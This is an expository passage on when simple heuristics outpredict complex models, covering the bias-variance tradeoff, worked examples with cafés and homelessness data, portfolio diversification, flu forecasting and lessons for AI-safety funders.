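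The same thing can happen, with milder consequences, whenever people act on their predictions. A foundation that expects a new organisation to succeed may give it more money and introduce it to other donors. If the organisation later succeeds, it will be partly because of this help, so its success is weak evidence that the foundation's staff can predict which organisations will do well.

### When the rules of the task change

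Even accurate feedback describes the past, so a kind environment can turn wicked if the future is different. Two sets of experiments from 2006 show that people learn well which heuristic suits a task but may be slow to give it up.

Rieskamp and Otto asked people to use several cues to choose repeatedly between two options, such as which of two companies was more creditworthy. After each choice, people learned whether they had been right. The most accurate method in some versions of the task was to go by the single best cue on which the options differed, while in others it was to weigh all the cues together. Over four studies, people's choices came to fit the method that worked best in their version. With quick and accurate feedback, people can learn whether a simple rule is good enough for the task.

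Rieskamp and Otto explain this with a theory in which every method has a running total that goes up when the method pays off. A person chooses each method with a probability equal to its share of the combined total. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the totals for two methods, she uses the first with probability

*q*₁ / (*q*₁ + *q*₂)

A simplified case shows why such a learner might be slow to change. Suppose her totals are 90 for the old method and 10 for an alternative, so she uses the old one 90% of the time. Then the environment changes so that the old method earns nothing and the alternative earns a point whenever she tries it. At first she tries it only one time in ten, so its total grows slowly, and she needs about 280 further decisions on average before she uses the two equally often. She would switch sooner if failures reduced the total, but even a tenth as many decisions would take 14 years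 if she made only two a year.

Bröder and Schiffer tested what people do after such a change. Their participants played a stock-market game, choosing between shares on the basis of several cues, and most settled on a method that suited the game's payoffs. Bröder and Schiffer then altered the payoffs so that a different method would earn more, but most participants kept using the old one. They had adapted when they were new to the game, so the routine they had formed probably held them back. An experienced person may therefore be at a disadvantage compared with a newcomer just after a field has changed, and her good record from before the change will make this hard for others to see.

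### From the game to the organisation

Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study professionals at work have long doubted that laboratory results apply there. Sterman offers some evidence that his results do. In American production figures from 1947 to 1987, as in the beer game, swings grow larger and come later as one moves from consumer goods back to raw materials. But business cycles have many possible causes, so the similarity does not prove that managers make the same mistake as the players.

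Sterman finds it hard to believe that a manager would forget what her own firm has on order. He suggests that the problem arises between firms, because none of them knows what its competitors have already started. Commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components are all unstable markets in which projects take a long time and rivals' plans are hard to see. Donors to AI safety could have the same problem. If five foundations notice a shortage of researchers and each funds a three-year training programme, all five programmes may produce graduates at once, when there are only enough jobs for the graduates of one. This could happen even if every foundation judged the shortage correctly and kept track of its own grants.

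Real organisations have more time and information than players in a 90-minute beer game. They can also keep records for decades, and their staff can talk to one another, which the game forbids. But their information is often out of date or contradictory, and the people in charge have many other decisions to make. The experiments do not show whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, so we cannot assume that organisations will do better or worse than the players.

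Experiments almost certainly make learning too easy in one respect. Einhorn and Hogarth cite the psychologist Brehmer's point that people in an experiment know there is something to learn, whereas people outside it may not. Even those who do know may be unsure what the lesson is, or whether they have learned it. Einhorn and Hogarth ask what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War. A player in the beer game gets a total cost in dollars at the end and can try again the same afternoon, but a government that has passed a law gets no agreed score, and the officials who drafted it may have moved on by the time its effects are visible. Einhorn and Hogarth also cite Hammond's observation that true experiments are the most powerful way to learn how one thing affects another but the hardest to carry out, so people mostly rely on the weakest way, unaided judgement.

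## Why ignoring information can improve predictions

The players in Sterman's beer game did worse than a simple ordering rule that used no more information than they had. A simple rule can also predict better than a method that uses more information, even when the extra information takes no effort to get. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, call this a less-is-more effect. They claim that there is typically a point beyond which more information or calculation makes predictions worse, not that knowing less is always better. This effect, unlike the wish to save effort, is a good reason to use a heuristic even when a decision is important and there is plenty of time.

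### Bias, variance and irreducible error

The explanation comes from statistics. Any method that learns from data would have given somewhat different predictions if the data had come out differently. Imagine applying one method to many samples from the same environment and measuring how far each prediction is from the truth. The average squared error has three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

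Irreducible error comes from variation that no method could predict, such as the results of tossing a fair coin. Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their average. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much has bias but no variance, while one that shows a different weight each time you step on it but is right on average has only variance.

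Here "bias" means only systematic error, although psychologists often use the word to mean a departure from logic or probability theory. A method with some bias may be more accurate than one with none. Thorstad and Mogensen use the same decomposition of error when they discuss heuristics for decisions about the distant future.

A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but it also fits chance variation in the sample, which raises its variance. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* illustrates this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. Brighton and Gigerenzer fitted curves to small random samples of days and used them to predict the temperature on the other days. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve with five adjustable numbers made the best predictions, and one with 13 did worse.

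Nobody knows the true pattern behind London's temperatures, so Brighton and Gigerenzer could not measure bias there. They invented a town and chose its seasonal pattern themselves. Some of their curves were too simple to follow this pattern, however much data was used to fit them. One of these still predicted better than a curve with 11 adjustable numbers. The 11-number curve was flexible enough to follow the pattern, but it fitted too closely to whichever 30 days were in the sample.

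The best method also depends on how much data there is. In *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, Brighton (2020) compared two ways of locating the home of a burglar who committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County. One method takes the midpoint of the crimes. The other gives every spot on the map a probability, assuming that burglars offend less often further from home. With all 15 burglaries, the probability map was almost exactly right and the midpoint was about 1.5 km out. But when Brighton gave both methods random selections of fewer than nine burglaries, the midpoint was closer on average. The midpoint has a large bias at every sample size, but it moves little when one burglary replaces another, whereas the map's best guess changes a lot. The threshold of nine applies to this burglar and would be different for others.

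But a simple method does not always have the lower variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. The user ranks the cues by how often each has pointed the right way, goes down the list until one favours either option, and ignores the rest. They compared this rule with a more careful version, which allows for overlap between the cues when ranking them, in two artificial environments. The simple version predicted better in one and worse in the other, although it had no bias in either. Differences in variance explained almost all of both results.

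### Ten cafés

Suppose an office worker wants to predict the average wait at each of ten nearby cafés. The average wait in the area is ten minutes. The cafés' own averages vary around that with a variance of 1, so about two-thirds of them are between nine and eleven minutes. The wait at any one café also varies from day to day with a variance of 9, or typically by about three minutes. Because she is predicting averages, we can leave out irreducible error. Predicting the wait on a particular day would add 9 to every method's mean squared error but wouldn't change how the methods rank.

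Her colleague uses a simple rule and predicts ten minutes for every café. His predictions do not depend on any visits, so their variance is zero. His bias at each café is the difference between ten minutes and that café's average. The squares of these differences average 1, so his expected error is also 1.

She visits each café four times and uses the average of those visits. Her method has no bias, but the averages vary by chance. The variance of an average of *n* visits is 9/*n*, so her expected error is 9/4, or 2.25. After 40 visits, she predicts worse than a colleague who has never visited any of the cafés. She would need more than nine visits to each café to bring her expected error below his, which is 1.

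Most of the differences she sees between the cafés are luck, even though her arithmetic is correct and her visits contain real information. This is because the cafés are so similar and the days vary so much. Her ten averages will have a variance of about 3.25, and 2.25 of that, or 69%, comes from which days she happened to go.

Now suppose all the cafés replace their staff. Each gets a new average, unrelated to the old one, again with a variance of 1 around ten minutes. Her colleague's error is still 1, but if she relies on her old visits, her error rises to 4.25: 2.25 from luck, 1 from the old differences between the cafés, and 1 from the new ones. Many more old visits would remove the error from luck but still leave an error of 2, so the rule would predict better however many old visits she had made.

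Suppose instead that the staff stay but a large office block opens nearby, and the average wait at every café rises by two minutes. The colleague still expects ten minutes, so his error rises from 1 to 1 + 2², or 5. If she relies on her old visits, her error is 2.25 + 2², or 6.25, so his rule is still more accurate. If she makes four new visits to each café and uses only those, her error falls back to 2.25, less than half of his.

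A rule can therefore beat its rival and still be badly wrong. The colleague needs new feedback to find out about the longer queues, because neither his rule nor the old records would show them. Comparing the rule with its rival would only reassure him that his is better.

But he needs less of it than she needs to tell the cafés apart. If nothing had changed, the average of 40 new visits, four to each café, would typically be within about 0.6 minutes of twelve, so a two-minute rise would stand out. If he then updated his rule to expect the new average at every café, his error would be about 1.1, half that of her ten separate estimates. When there are few results for each option, pooling them to update a simple rule can be better than abandoning the rule.

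Whether the rise matters depends on the decision. Someone who only wants the shortest queue can ignore a change that affects every café equally, but someone deciding whether there is time for coffee has to account for it. Similarly, if all new AI laboratories become less likely to succeed, a foundation that overlooks the change could still choose well between five of them, but it might badly misjudge whether to support any.

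### The case for heuristics in unstable worlds

Gigerenzer and Brighton end their paper by asking how to design a mind for different worlds. In a world where the future repeats the past, perfect memory would be ideal. They mention Shereshevsky, a Russian who could recite a page forwards and backwards but struggled to summarise it. In a fairly stable world with plenty of data, a flexible learner that can represent any pattern would do well. Their third design is a set of simple, biased tools for a world where samples are small and "the future may change in unforeseen ways". They think many experts live in this last kind of world.

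Gigerenzer (2023) describes a similar idea, the "stable-world principle", in *Psychological AI*. Complex algorithms, according to this principle, work best in well-defined, stable situations with a lot of data, such as chess and Go. For unstable problems, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, he reports that simple algorithms with a few cues typically do as well as complex ones.

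This claim goes further than the theory behind it. Gigerenzer and Brighton give three reasons why simple rules can win, none of which involves change. Simple rules reduce variance rather than bias, variance matters most when observations are few, and it matters more when observations are noisy. The colleague's rule predicted better than four visits to each café did before anything had changed. The argument extends to unstable environments only if change makes old data irrelevant and so leaves few useful observations, as happened when the cafés replaced their staff. But change can also make the rule itself out of date, as the new office block did.

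Many of the tests that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite also involve no change in the environment. Researchers split one set of data at random, fitted each method to one part and checked it on the other. Gigerenzer distinguishes this from real forecasting, because repeated sampling from the same population creates what he calls a small world. By his own standard, such tests support simple rules where data are scarce, but they do not show how well the rules would work where the future differs from the past.

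His main example of a changing world is the flu. From 2008, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. Engineers chose its 45 variables from 50 million search queries. Its training data came from years in which flu peaked in winter, and it badly underestimated the swine flu in the summer of 2009. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a rule that predicts this week's share will be the same as last week's. Between 2007 and 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

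Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried predicting that the share would equal the figure from a year earlier. This rule also uses only one number, but its average error was 0.73 percentage points, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends. So simplicity alone cannot explain the success of last week's figure. It worked because a government agency counted flu visits every week and published the result within days. Gigerenzer reports that in a later contest no complex model beat the latest figure at predicting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four weeks. Heuristics can do well in a changing world if their users get feedback faster than the world changes. Someone who has to wait three years to see the effects of a law is in a position closer to that of a forecaster using last year's flu figures.

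### How far this conflicts with the research on intuition

Kahneman and Klein hold that people develop skilled intuition only in regular environments, while Gigerenzer and Brighton recommend heuristics for unstable ones. These views seem to conflict if a fire commander's hunch is a heuristic.

Much of the contradiction disappears because the two views compare different things. Kahneman and Klein ask whether a person's judgement is good enough to trust, while Gigerenzer and Brighton ask which of several methods makes smaller errors. Brighton explicitly says that calling a method ecologically rational means that it predicts better than the alternatives, not that it is the best possible method. It may not even be a good one. For example, the ten-minute rule was still a poor guide after the office block opened, although it was better than the old records.

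The two views also fit some of the same evidence. Kahneman and Klein found that simple formulas do well where cues are weak. Gigerenzer and Brighton would expect this, because weak cues leave a lot of noise that a more flexible method can mistake for a pattern.

But they still differ over how much stability a heuristic needs, and Gigerenzer and Brighton's own evidence counts against a sweeping version of their claim. A user of take-the-best needs to know which cues are most reliable. In one experiment, two of the cues were right 70% and 69% of the time, and Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that even a person with perfect memory would need at least 100 trials with feedback to learn which was better. Putting two such similar cues in the wrong order would do little harm, but somebody still has to learn which cues are worth using and which way they point. That takes feedback from an environment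 that stays the same long enough.

Other heuristics on their list also depend on stability or feedback. They consider imitating the majority suitable where the environment is stable or changes slowly. They also say that people select heuristics partly by feedback, as in Rieskamp and Otto's model. For a new task, they describe a more cautious rule: choose an option as soon as two cues favour it. This works well when people know little about how reliable the cues are, but they still have to know which option each cue favours.

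Dividing money equally among several funds depends much less on experience than ranking them does, because it requires no estimates of how each fund will do. An investor can therefore keep using it after a change that makes a learned ranking useless. However, it won't protect her from losses if all the funds start losing money.

So whether a heuristic suits an unstable world depends on which past patterns it relies on and whether those patterns change. The rule "Back founders who have already built something difficult" would survive many changes in AI technology, but it relies on past achievement continuing to predict success. If AI systems took over most of the work that used to set such founders apart, the rule could fail while sounding as sensible as before.

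### Giving information less weight

The café example has so far offered only two choices, and both ignore something. The colleague ignores the visits, and the office worker ignores the fact that cafés in the area average ten minutes. She could use both:

prediction = 10 + *w* × (average of her visits − 10)

Here *w* is the weight she gives to her visits. If *w* is 0, she is following her colleague's rule, and if *w* is 1, she is relying on her visits alone. Before anything changes, her expected error after four visits to each café is

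(1 − *w*)² × 1 + *w*² × 2.25

The error is lowest, at 0.69, when *w* is about 0.31. If her four visits to a café averaged 14 minutes, she should expect to wait about 11.2 minutes. She does not need the exact weight, because any value between 0 and 0.62 gives a lower error than the rule. The best weight after *n* visits is *n*/(*n* + 9), so it rises towards 1 with more visits.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) generalize this argument in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data, and the stronger it is, the more data it takes to change their mind. Parpart and colleagues argue that less-is-more effects arise when a complex method gives the data too much weight relative to prior knowledge. Ignoring the data may then improve predictions, but giving it less weight would be better still.

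Their first proof concerns tallying, a rule in which one counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. Suppose someone wants to predict whether Germany or England will win a football match from their league positions, their last match against each other, their recent goals and which team is at home. With tallying, each cue gets one vote. With linear regression, a standard statistical method, one estimates a separate weight for each cue from past matches. A variant called ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

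(sum of squared errors on past matches) + *θ* × (sum of squared weights)

*θ* sets the strength of the prior. When *θ* is 0, the method is ordinary regression. A larger *θ* pulls all the weights towards zero, as if the forecaster had believed from the start that no cue matters much. *θ* equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance the forecaster expects in the true weights. The 9 in the office worker's formula, *n*/(*n* + 9), is the same ratio, because her noise has a variance of 9 and her cafés differ with a variance of 1.

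Parpart and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows which way each cue points, and prove that as *θ* grows without limit, the weights shrink towards zero while their ratios approach one. Only the ratios matter for choosing a winner, so each cue gets one vote. Tallying is therefore what a Bayesian would do if her belief that all cues matter equally were so strong that no evidence could change it. In a second model, the strong prior makes the forecaster disregard overlap between cues, and when that prior is taken to its extreme, the model becomes take-the-best.

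Parpart and colleagues tried priors of different strengths on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to show the advantages of simple rules. An intermediate prior predicted best in all 20, whether the method had learned from few cases or many. Ordinary regression also beat tallying once both had the right direction for each cue, which suggests that regression did badly in earlier comparisons partly because it got some directions wrong. They conclude that "ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal".

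The flu forecasts offer some support for this. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) tested forecasts that combined Google's estimates with earlier official flu figures. These had between 16% and 53% less error than the official figures alone, depending on how much past data they used. Google's estimates alone were less accurate than the previous week's figure, but ignoring them completely would have made the forecasts worse.

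Brighton rejects this kind of argument, objecting that explaining a heuristic's success by how well its prior matches the environment requires knowing the environment's probabilities, which often nobody does. He adds that a method can do well even if its assumptions are false, and sometimes because they are false. The café example shows why not knowing the probabilities matters. If the variance of the cafés' averages were only 0.1, a weight of 0.31 would give an error of 0.26, while the rule's error would be 0.1. Parpart and colleagues could try many priors and see which predicted best, but a forecaster has to choose one in advance.

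This is a good reason not to expect the perfect weight, but it does not justify tallying. Brighton wants researchers to judge methods by comparing their errors, without assuming that they know the true probabilities. The intermediate methods had smaller errors than tallying in all 20 data sets.

These tests do not cover a changing world, because Parpart and colleagues also split fixed sets of data at random. In the café example, a weight of 0.31 gives these expected errors after each change:

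| | Expect ten minutes | Average of four visits | Weight of 0.31 on the visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| New staff, old visits | 1 | 4.25 | 1.31 |
| Office block opens, old visits | 5 | 6.25 | 4.69 |
| Office block opens, new visits | 5 | 2.25 | 2.61 |

Once the staff change, giving any weight to the old visits makes her predictions worse. The same weighting counts the new visits too little after the office block opens, so her predictions stay too close to ten minutes.

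Parpart and colleagues could reply that the office worker should change the weight when the world changes. If she knew that the staff had left, she would use that information to give her old visits no weight. But often she would only suspect a change. If she thought there was an even chance that they had left, her best weight would be about 0.15 and her expected error 0.92. This is only slightly better than the rule's error of 1, which her colleague achieved without choosing a weight or making 40 visits.

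A funder whose past grants date from before a major change in AI is in a similar position. A few old results for each kind of grant probably deserve a little weight, but ignoring them may make little difference. It matters far more whether she notices that grants of every kind now do better or worse than before.

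## How simple rules perform against complex models on real data

Simple rules owe much of their reputation to tests on past data. Researchers collect many similar cases with known outcomes, fit each method to some of them, and count how often it predicts the others correctly. One of the most successful methods in these tests is take-the-best, in which a person chooses between two options using only the most reliable cue that favours one over the other.

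### Take-the-best on four cities

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, illustrate the rule with data on homelessness in 50 American cities. The task is to say which of two cities has the higher rate. A cue has the value 1 if it points to a high rate and 0 if it doesn't. Here are four of the cities, with the most reliable cue at the top:

| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
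|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homeless people per million* | *10,526* | *6,618* | *5,024* | *2,671* |

To compare Chicago with New Orleans, the user starts with rent control. Neither city has it, so she moves on to vacant homes. Chicago has few and New Orleans has many, so she correctly picks Chicago without looking at the other four cues. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the last cue, public housing. Between Chicago and New York, she wrongly picks New York on rent control alone. She is right on five of the six pairs. Tallying, or counting the 1s in each column, happens to give the same six answers for these four cities.

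The ranking of the cues comes from past cases. The validity of a cue is

*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

where *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives, counting only pairs of cities that differ on it. Rent control has a validity of 0.90 across the full data. Among the four cities above, it separates four pairs and is right about three, so its validity there is only 0.75. Public housing is right about all four pairs that it separates. Someone who knew only these cities would rank it above rent control, although it comes last in the full data. She would also think that a warm climate points to less homelessness, because that cue is wrong in two of its three pairs.

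Take-the-best is easy to use, but someone has to build it first. In a similar task, people use nine cues to judge which of two German cities is larger. The 83 cities form 3,403 pairs, and checking every pair on every cue takes 30,627 comparisons. Critics have used this figure to argue that building this simple rule takes a lot of work.

### Twenty data sets

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on 20 data sets with between 11 and 395 cases each. The outcomes included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and the dropout rates of Chicago schools. The researchers split each data set in half at random, let the methods learn from one half and predict the other, and repeated this 1,000 times. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, give the average share of pairs that each method got right, where guessing would score 50%:

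| Method | Cues cut to yes or no | Cues as full numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Go by one cue, chosen at random | 65% | – |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 73% | – |

Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue, and naive Bayes combines all the cues as if they were independent. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking experienced decision theorists to predict the result. The theorists typically expected take-the-best to do five to ten percentage points worse than regression, and none predicted that it would do better.

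Take-the-best beat regression partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. They reduced most cues to above or below the median, so a city slightly warmer than the median counted the same as the hottest city in the country. When both methods could use the full numbers, they tied. The tie is still surprising, because two cities almost never have exactly the same temperature or vacancy rate, so someone using take-the-best with full numbers usually decides by the first cue alone.

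More sophisticated methods did a little better. Besides naive Bayes, Martignon and Laskey tried a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another and took days of computing time. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best came within three percentage points of the network on average. A lender with a million customers would probably pay for those three points, but someone choosing a city to visit would not.

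Chater and three colleagues also compared take-the-best with a neural network and a method that builds decision trees, using the German cities. The rule matched or beat them when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, but lost when it learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that the tests included cities the methods had learned from, which favours a method that memorises. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size, and he found much the same on most of the 20 data sets.

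Take-the-best loses nothing by ignoring the remaining cues when each cue outweighs all the weaker ones combined. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Adding up the weights always gives the same answer as stopping at the first cue that separates the options. Four of the 20 data sets had weights of this kind. If the weights were 4, 3, 3 and 3 instead, two of the weaker cues together could outweigh the strongest, and someone who stopped at the first cue would miss this.

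### Equal weights

A person can also use every cue and ignore how much each one matters. Tallying does this with yes-or-no cues. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, made the case for the same approach with numbers. He first put the cues on a common scale:

*z* = (value − average) / standard deviation

and then added up the *z*'s. Suppose one applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, while another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant. If test scores typically vary by 50 points and grades by 0.25, the first applicant is 1.4 units ahead on the test and 1.6 units behind on grades, so the second applicant wins narrowly.

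Dawes compared equal weights with human judges and with regression. These are the correlations between the predictions and what happened, where 1 would be perfect:

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
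| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. The evidence that they beat regression is weaker than it looks. The second and third rows concern the same students, so there are only three separate comparisons, and regression won the largest, Goldberg's study of 861 patients. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per variable before it is likely to improve on equal weights. A foundation that scored its applicants on ten qualities would therefore need 150 to 200 past grants with known results.

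Exact weights matter little because different weightings tend to produce similar scores. If one person counts the first of two unrelated cues double and another counts the second double, their scores still correlate at 0.8. Dawes and Corrigan drew the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against. These random formulas did better on average than the judges in all four comparisons above.

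Experts are still useful for deciding what to look for, even when a formula combines their observations better than they do. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features, and gave each patient an overall rating of severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

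### Dividing money equally

An investor who divides her money equally among *N* assets puts 1/*N* of it in each and estimates nothing. The standard alternative, which Harry Markowitz developed in 1952, is to estimate each asset's expected return and how the assets move together, and then calculate the best mixture. Investors often judge the result by its Sharpe ratio:

(average return − return on a risk-free asset) / standard deviation of the return

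*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of an article published in 2009, compared dividing a portfolio equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. None of the models was consistently better on the Sharpe ratio or two other measures, although several were designed to cope with estimation error.

A small error in estimating returns can lead to a reckless portfolio. In an example from the draft, two assets both have an expected return of 8%, are equally risky and move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best mixture is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the calculated portfolio has 635% of her money in that asset, funded partly by selling borrowed shares of the second asset worth 535% of her money. The error would not affect an investor who simply divided her money equally.

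DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data the basic Markowitz model would need to do better. With figures typical of American shares, the answer was about 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Investors usually have 60 or 120 months. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive a formula that explains these numbers. For large portfolios, equal division wins if

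*N* / *T* > (1 − *d*²) / (1 + *d*²/*S*²)

Here *T* is the number of months of data, *S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, and *d* is the fraction of *S* that equal division achieves. If *S* is 0.144, close to the figure for large American companies, and *d* is 0.85, an investor with 25 assets needs about 3,200 months. If *d* is 0.5, she needs about 430 months, or 36 years. The well-known figure of 3,000 months thus assumes that equal division is already close to the best possible. Yuan and Zhou show that this holds when a single common influence drives all the returns and the random variation specific to each asset averages out across many assets. We should not expect the same figure where some options are far better than others.

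*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replies that the fault lay in the forecasts given to the models. Investors who estimated expected returns from short recent samples got implausible numbers. With longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat portfolios split equally among the assets on new data. Kritzman and colleagues restated the argument in 2025, singling out the practice of projecting the last five years' returns into the future. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) also finds that an investor with modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimising.

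The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues also blame errors in estimating expected returns most, and they offer equal division as a benchmark rather than as advice. But bad return forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because their most successful model ignored expected returns and only minimised risk. Its Sharpe ratio was still not reliably higher than that of equal division in any of the seven data sets. Calculation helps when the investor knows something that a short record does not contain, such as what return is plausible.

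How well equal division works also depends on the options. DeMiguel and colleagues divided money among reasonable investments, such as industries and national stock markets. A foundation that divided its budget equally among all applicants would have no assurance that each was worth funding. Some decisions, such as whether a laboratory should release a model, can't be divided at all.

### Flu and sudden change

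The flu forecasts were a harder test than most of these contests because the methods had to predict later years rather than a random part of the same data. After Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu of 2009, its engineers raised the number of variables from 45 to about 160. Katsikopoulos and colleagues recount that the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google revised it twice more and closed it in 2015. The errors may have occurred because news about flu makes healthy people search for it, so a rise in searches would indicate less flu than it had in the training data.

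The rule of repeating last week's figure recovers quickly from a sudden change. Suppose flu visits jump from 2% to 5% of all visits and stay there. The rule is wrong by three percentage points in the first week and right in the second. A forecaster who used the average of the last 50 weeks would be off by 2.94 points in the second week. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, cite a more general proof by Castle, one of their critics. Castle's proof shows that if the average shifts without the forecaster noticing, the latest observation has no systematic error as a forecast for the following period, but the model that was best before the shift does.

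The original comparison slightly flattered the rule by using the health agency's final figures, which forecasters did not have at the time. With the figures as first published, the rule's average error rises from 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points, against 0.42 for Google. A regression that adjusted last week's figure using two estimated numbers did better still, at 0.24. The reply to the critics also tests a forecast that allows for the trend:

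forecast = last week + *a* × (last week − the week before)

If *a* is 0, this is the original rule. The value that worked best on earlier data was 0.44, so a rise from 2% to 3% gives a forecast of 3.44%. Using that value improved accuracy only slightly. The methods that started from last week's figure all did about equally well, which suggests that fresh data mattered more than using the simplest possible rule.

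### Machine learning

Simple rules have also done well against some machine learning. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not come back. As Katsikopoulos and colleagues report, Wübben and von Wangenheim tested this rule against a statistical model fitted to half of each firm's data. The rule was wrong for 23% of the airline's customers and the model for 27%. For the clothing firm, the figures were 17% and 25%, and at an online music shop the two methods tied. A later study covered 60 data sets on events that may or may not recur, including hospital admissions and terrorist attacks. A rule of this kind predicted them more accurately than random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

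In other tests, machine learning has beaten simple rules, as it did in flu forecasts three or four weeks ahead, or has improved results when combined with them. Yuan and Zhou substantially improved on equal division by combining it with portfolios chosen by machine learning. They warn that the improvement depends on those portfolios staying profitable, which theory does not guarantee. None of these tests involved the large AI models of 2026, which can use knowledge from far outside a table of cues, so a rule's victory over a random forest is little evidence of how it would do against them.

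### Knowing which way a cue points

In building a simple rule, knowing whether each cue counts for or against usually matters more than ranking the cues correctly. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* tests methods that learn from two to ten cases. With so few, take-the-best often ranked all three of the best cues wrongly, but this made little difference to its accuracy, whose correlation with the correctness of the ranking never exceeded 0.2. When the rule had learned from two cases, the correlation between its accuracy and the number of cues pointing the right way was between 0.6 and 0.7.

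Two cases were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten cases about 80%. This helps explain how take-the-best, using full numerical values, reached 74% accuracy after seeing only seven cases. Ranking the cues still has some value, since choosing cues at random scored six points lower than take-the-best in the contest on 20 data sets.

People who have no cases at all must rely on their ideas about how the world works. The researchers asked 50 students in Berlin which way 51 cues pointed, in ten of the data sets, and the students were right 67% of the time. Take-the-best then had the following accuracy:

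| | Learned from half the cases | Each student's own ideas | Directions chosen by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven data sets where students judged well | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Three data sets where they judged badly | 68% | 42% | 42% |

In the seven easier data sets, the students' common sense was as good as data on half the cases. In the other three, they did worse than chance. Some gap between the groups was inevitable because the researchers sorted the data sets after seeing the answers. But the students had not seen the answers and could not have known which group a data set was in.

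Following the majority of cues raised accuracy slightly in the easier data sets but made no difference in the harder ones. Adding cues can lower accuracy if people are wrong about which way the cues point. Suppose three independent cues each point the right way 60% of the time. The majority is then right in 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, of cases. If someone reads all three backwards, so that each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only about 35%.

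In one of the difficult data sets, stretches of highway with lower speed limits had more accidents. A likely reason is that authorities set low limits where a road is already dangerous. Anyone who assumed that a lower limit predicts fewer accidents would have been wrong. A funder could make the same kind of mistake by treating the safety incidents an AI laboratory reports as a mark against it, if the laboratories that look hardest for problems also find the most.

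### Rules without a contest

The researchers could discover mistakes like the one about speed limits because they had a measured outcome for many comparable cases: accident rates for 37 stretches of road, homelessness rates for 50 cities, and flu figures for more than 400 weeks. They could also see which simple rule predicted best. Knowing only that simple rules often do well would have been little help in choosing one, because the rules differed in accuracy. The three in the 1999 contest ranged from 65% to 71%, and using last year's flu figure as the forecast was over three times as inaccurate as using last week's. The advocate whose two simple rules disagree about an AI bill doesn't have several hundred similar AI laws to test them on.

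Dawes thought equal weights could be useful where nobody can measure the outcome. A university might want students who will flourish over a career, which it cannot observe for at least 20 years. He suggested adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, since all three are probably positively related to career success.

He also describes how Denver chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. The parties could not agree how much weight to give to stopping an attacker, injuring him and endangering bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each point, then weighted the points equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people than the old one and less likely to injure them, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

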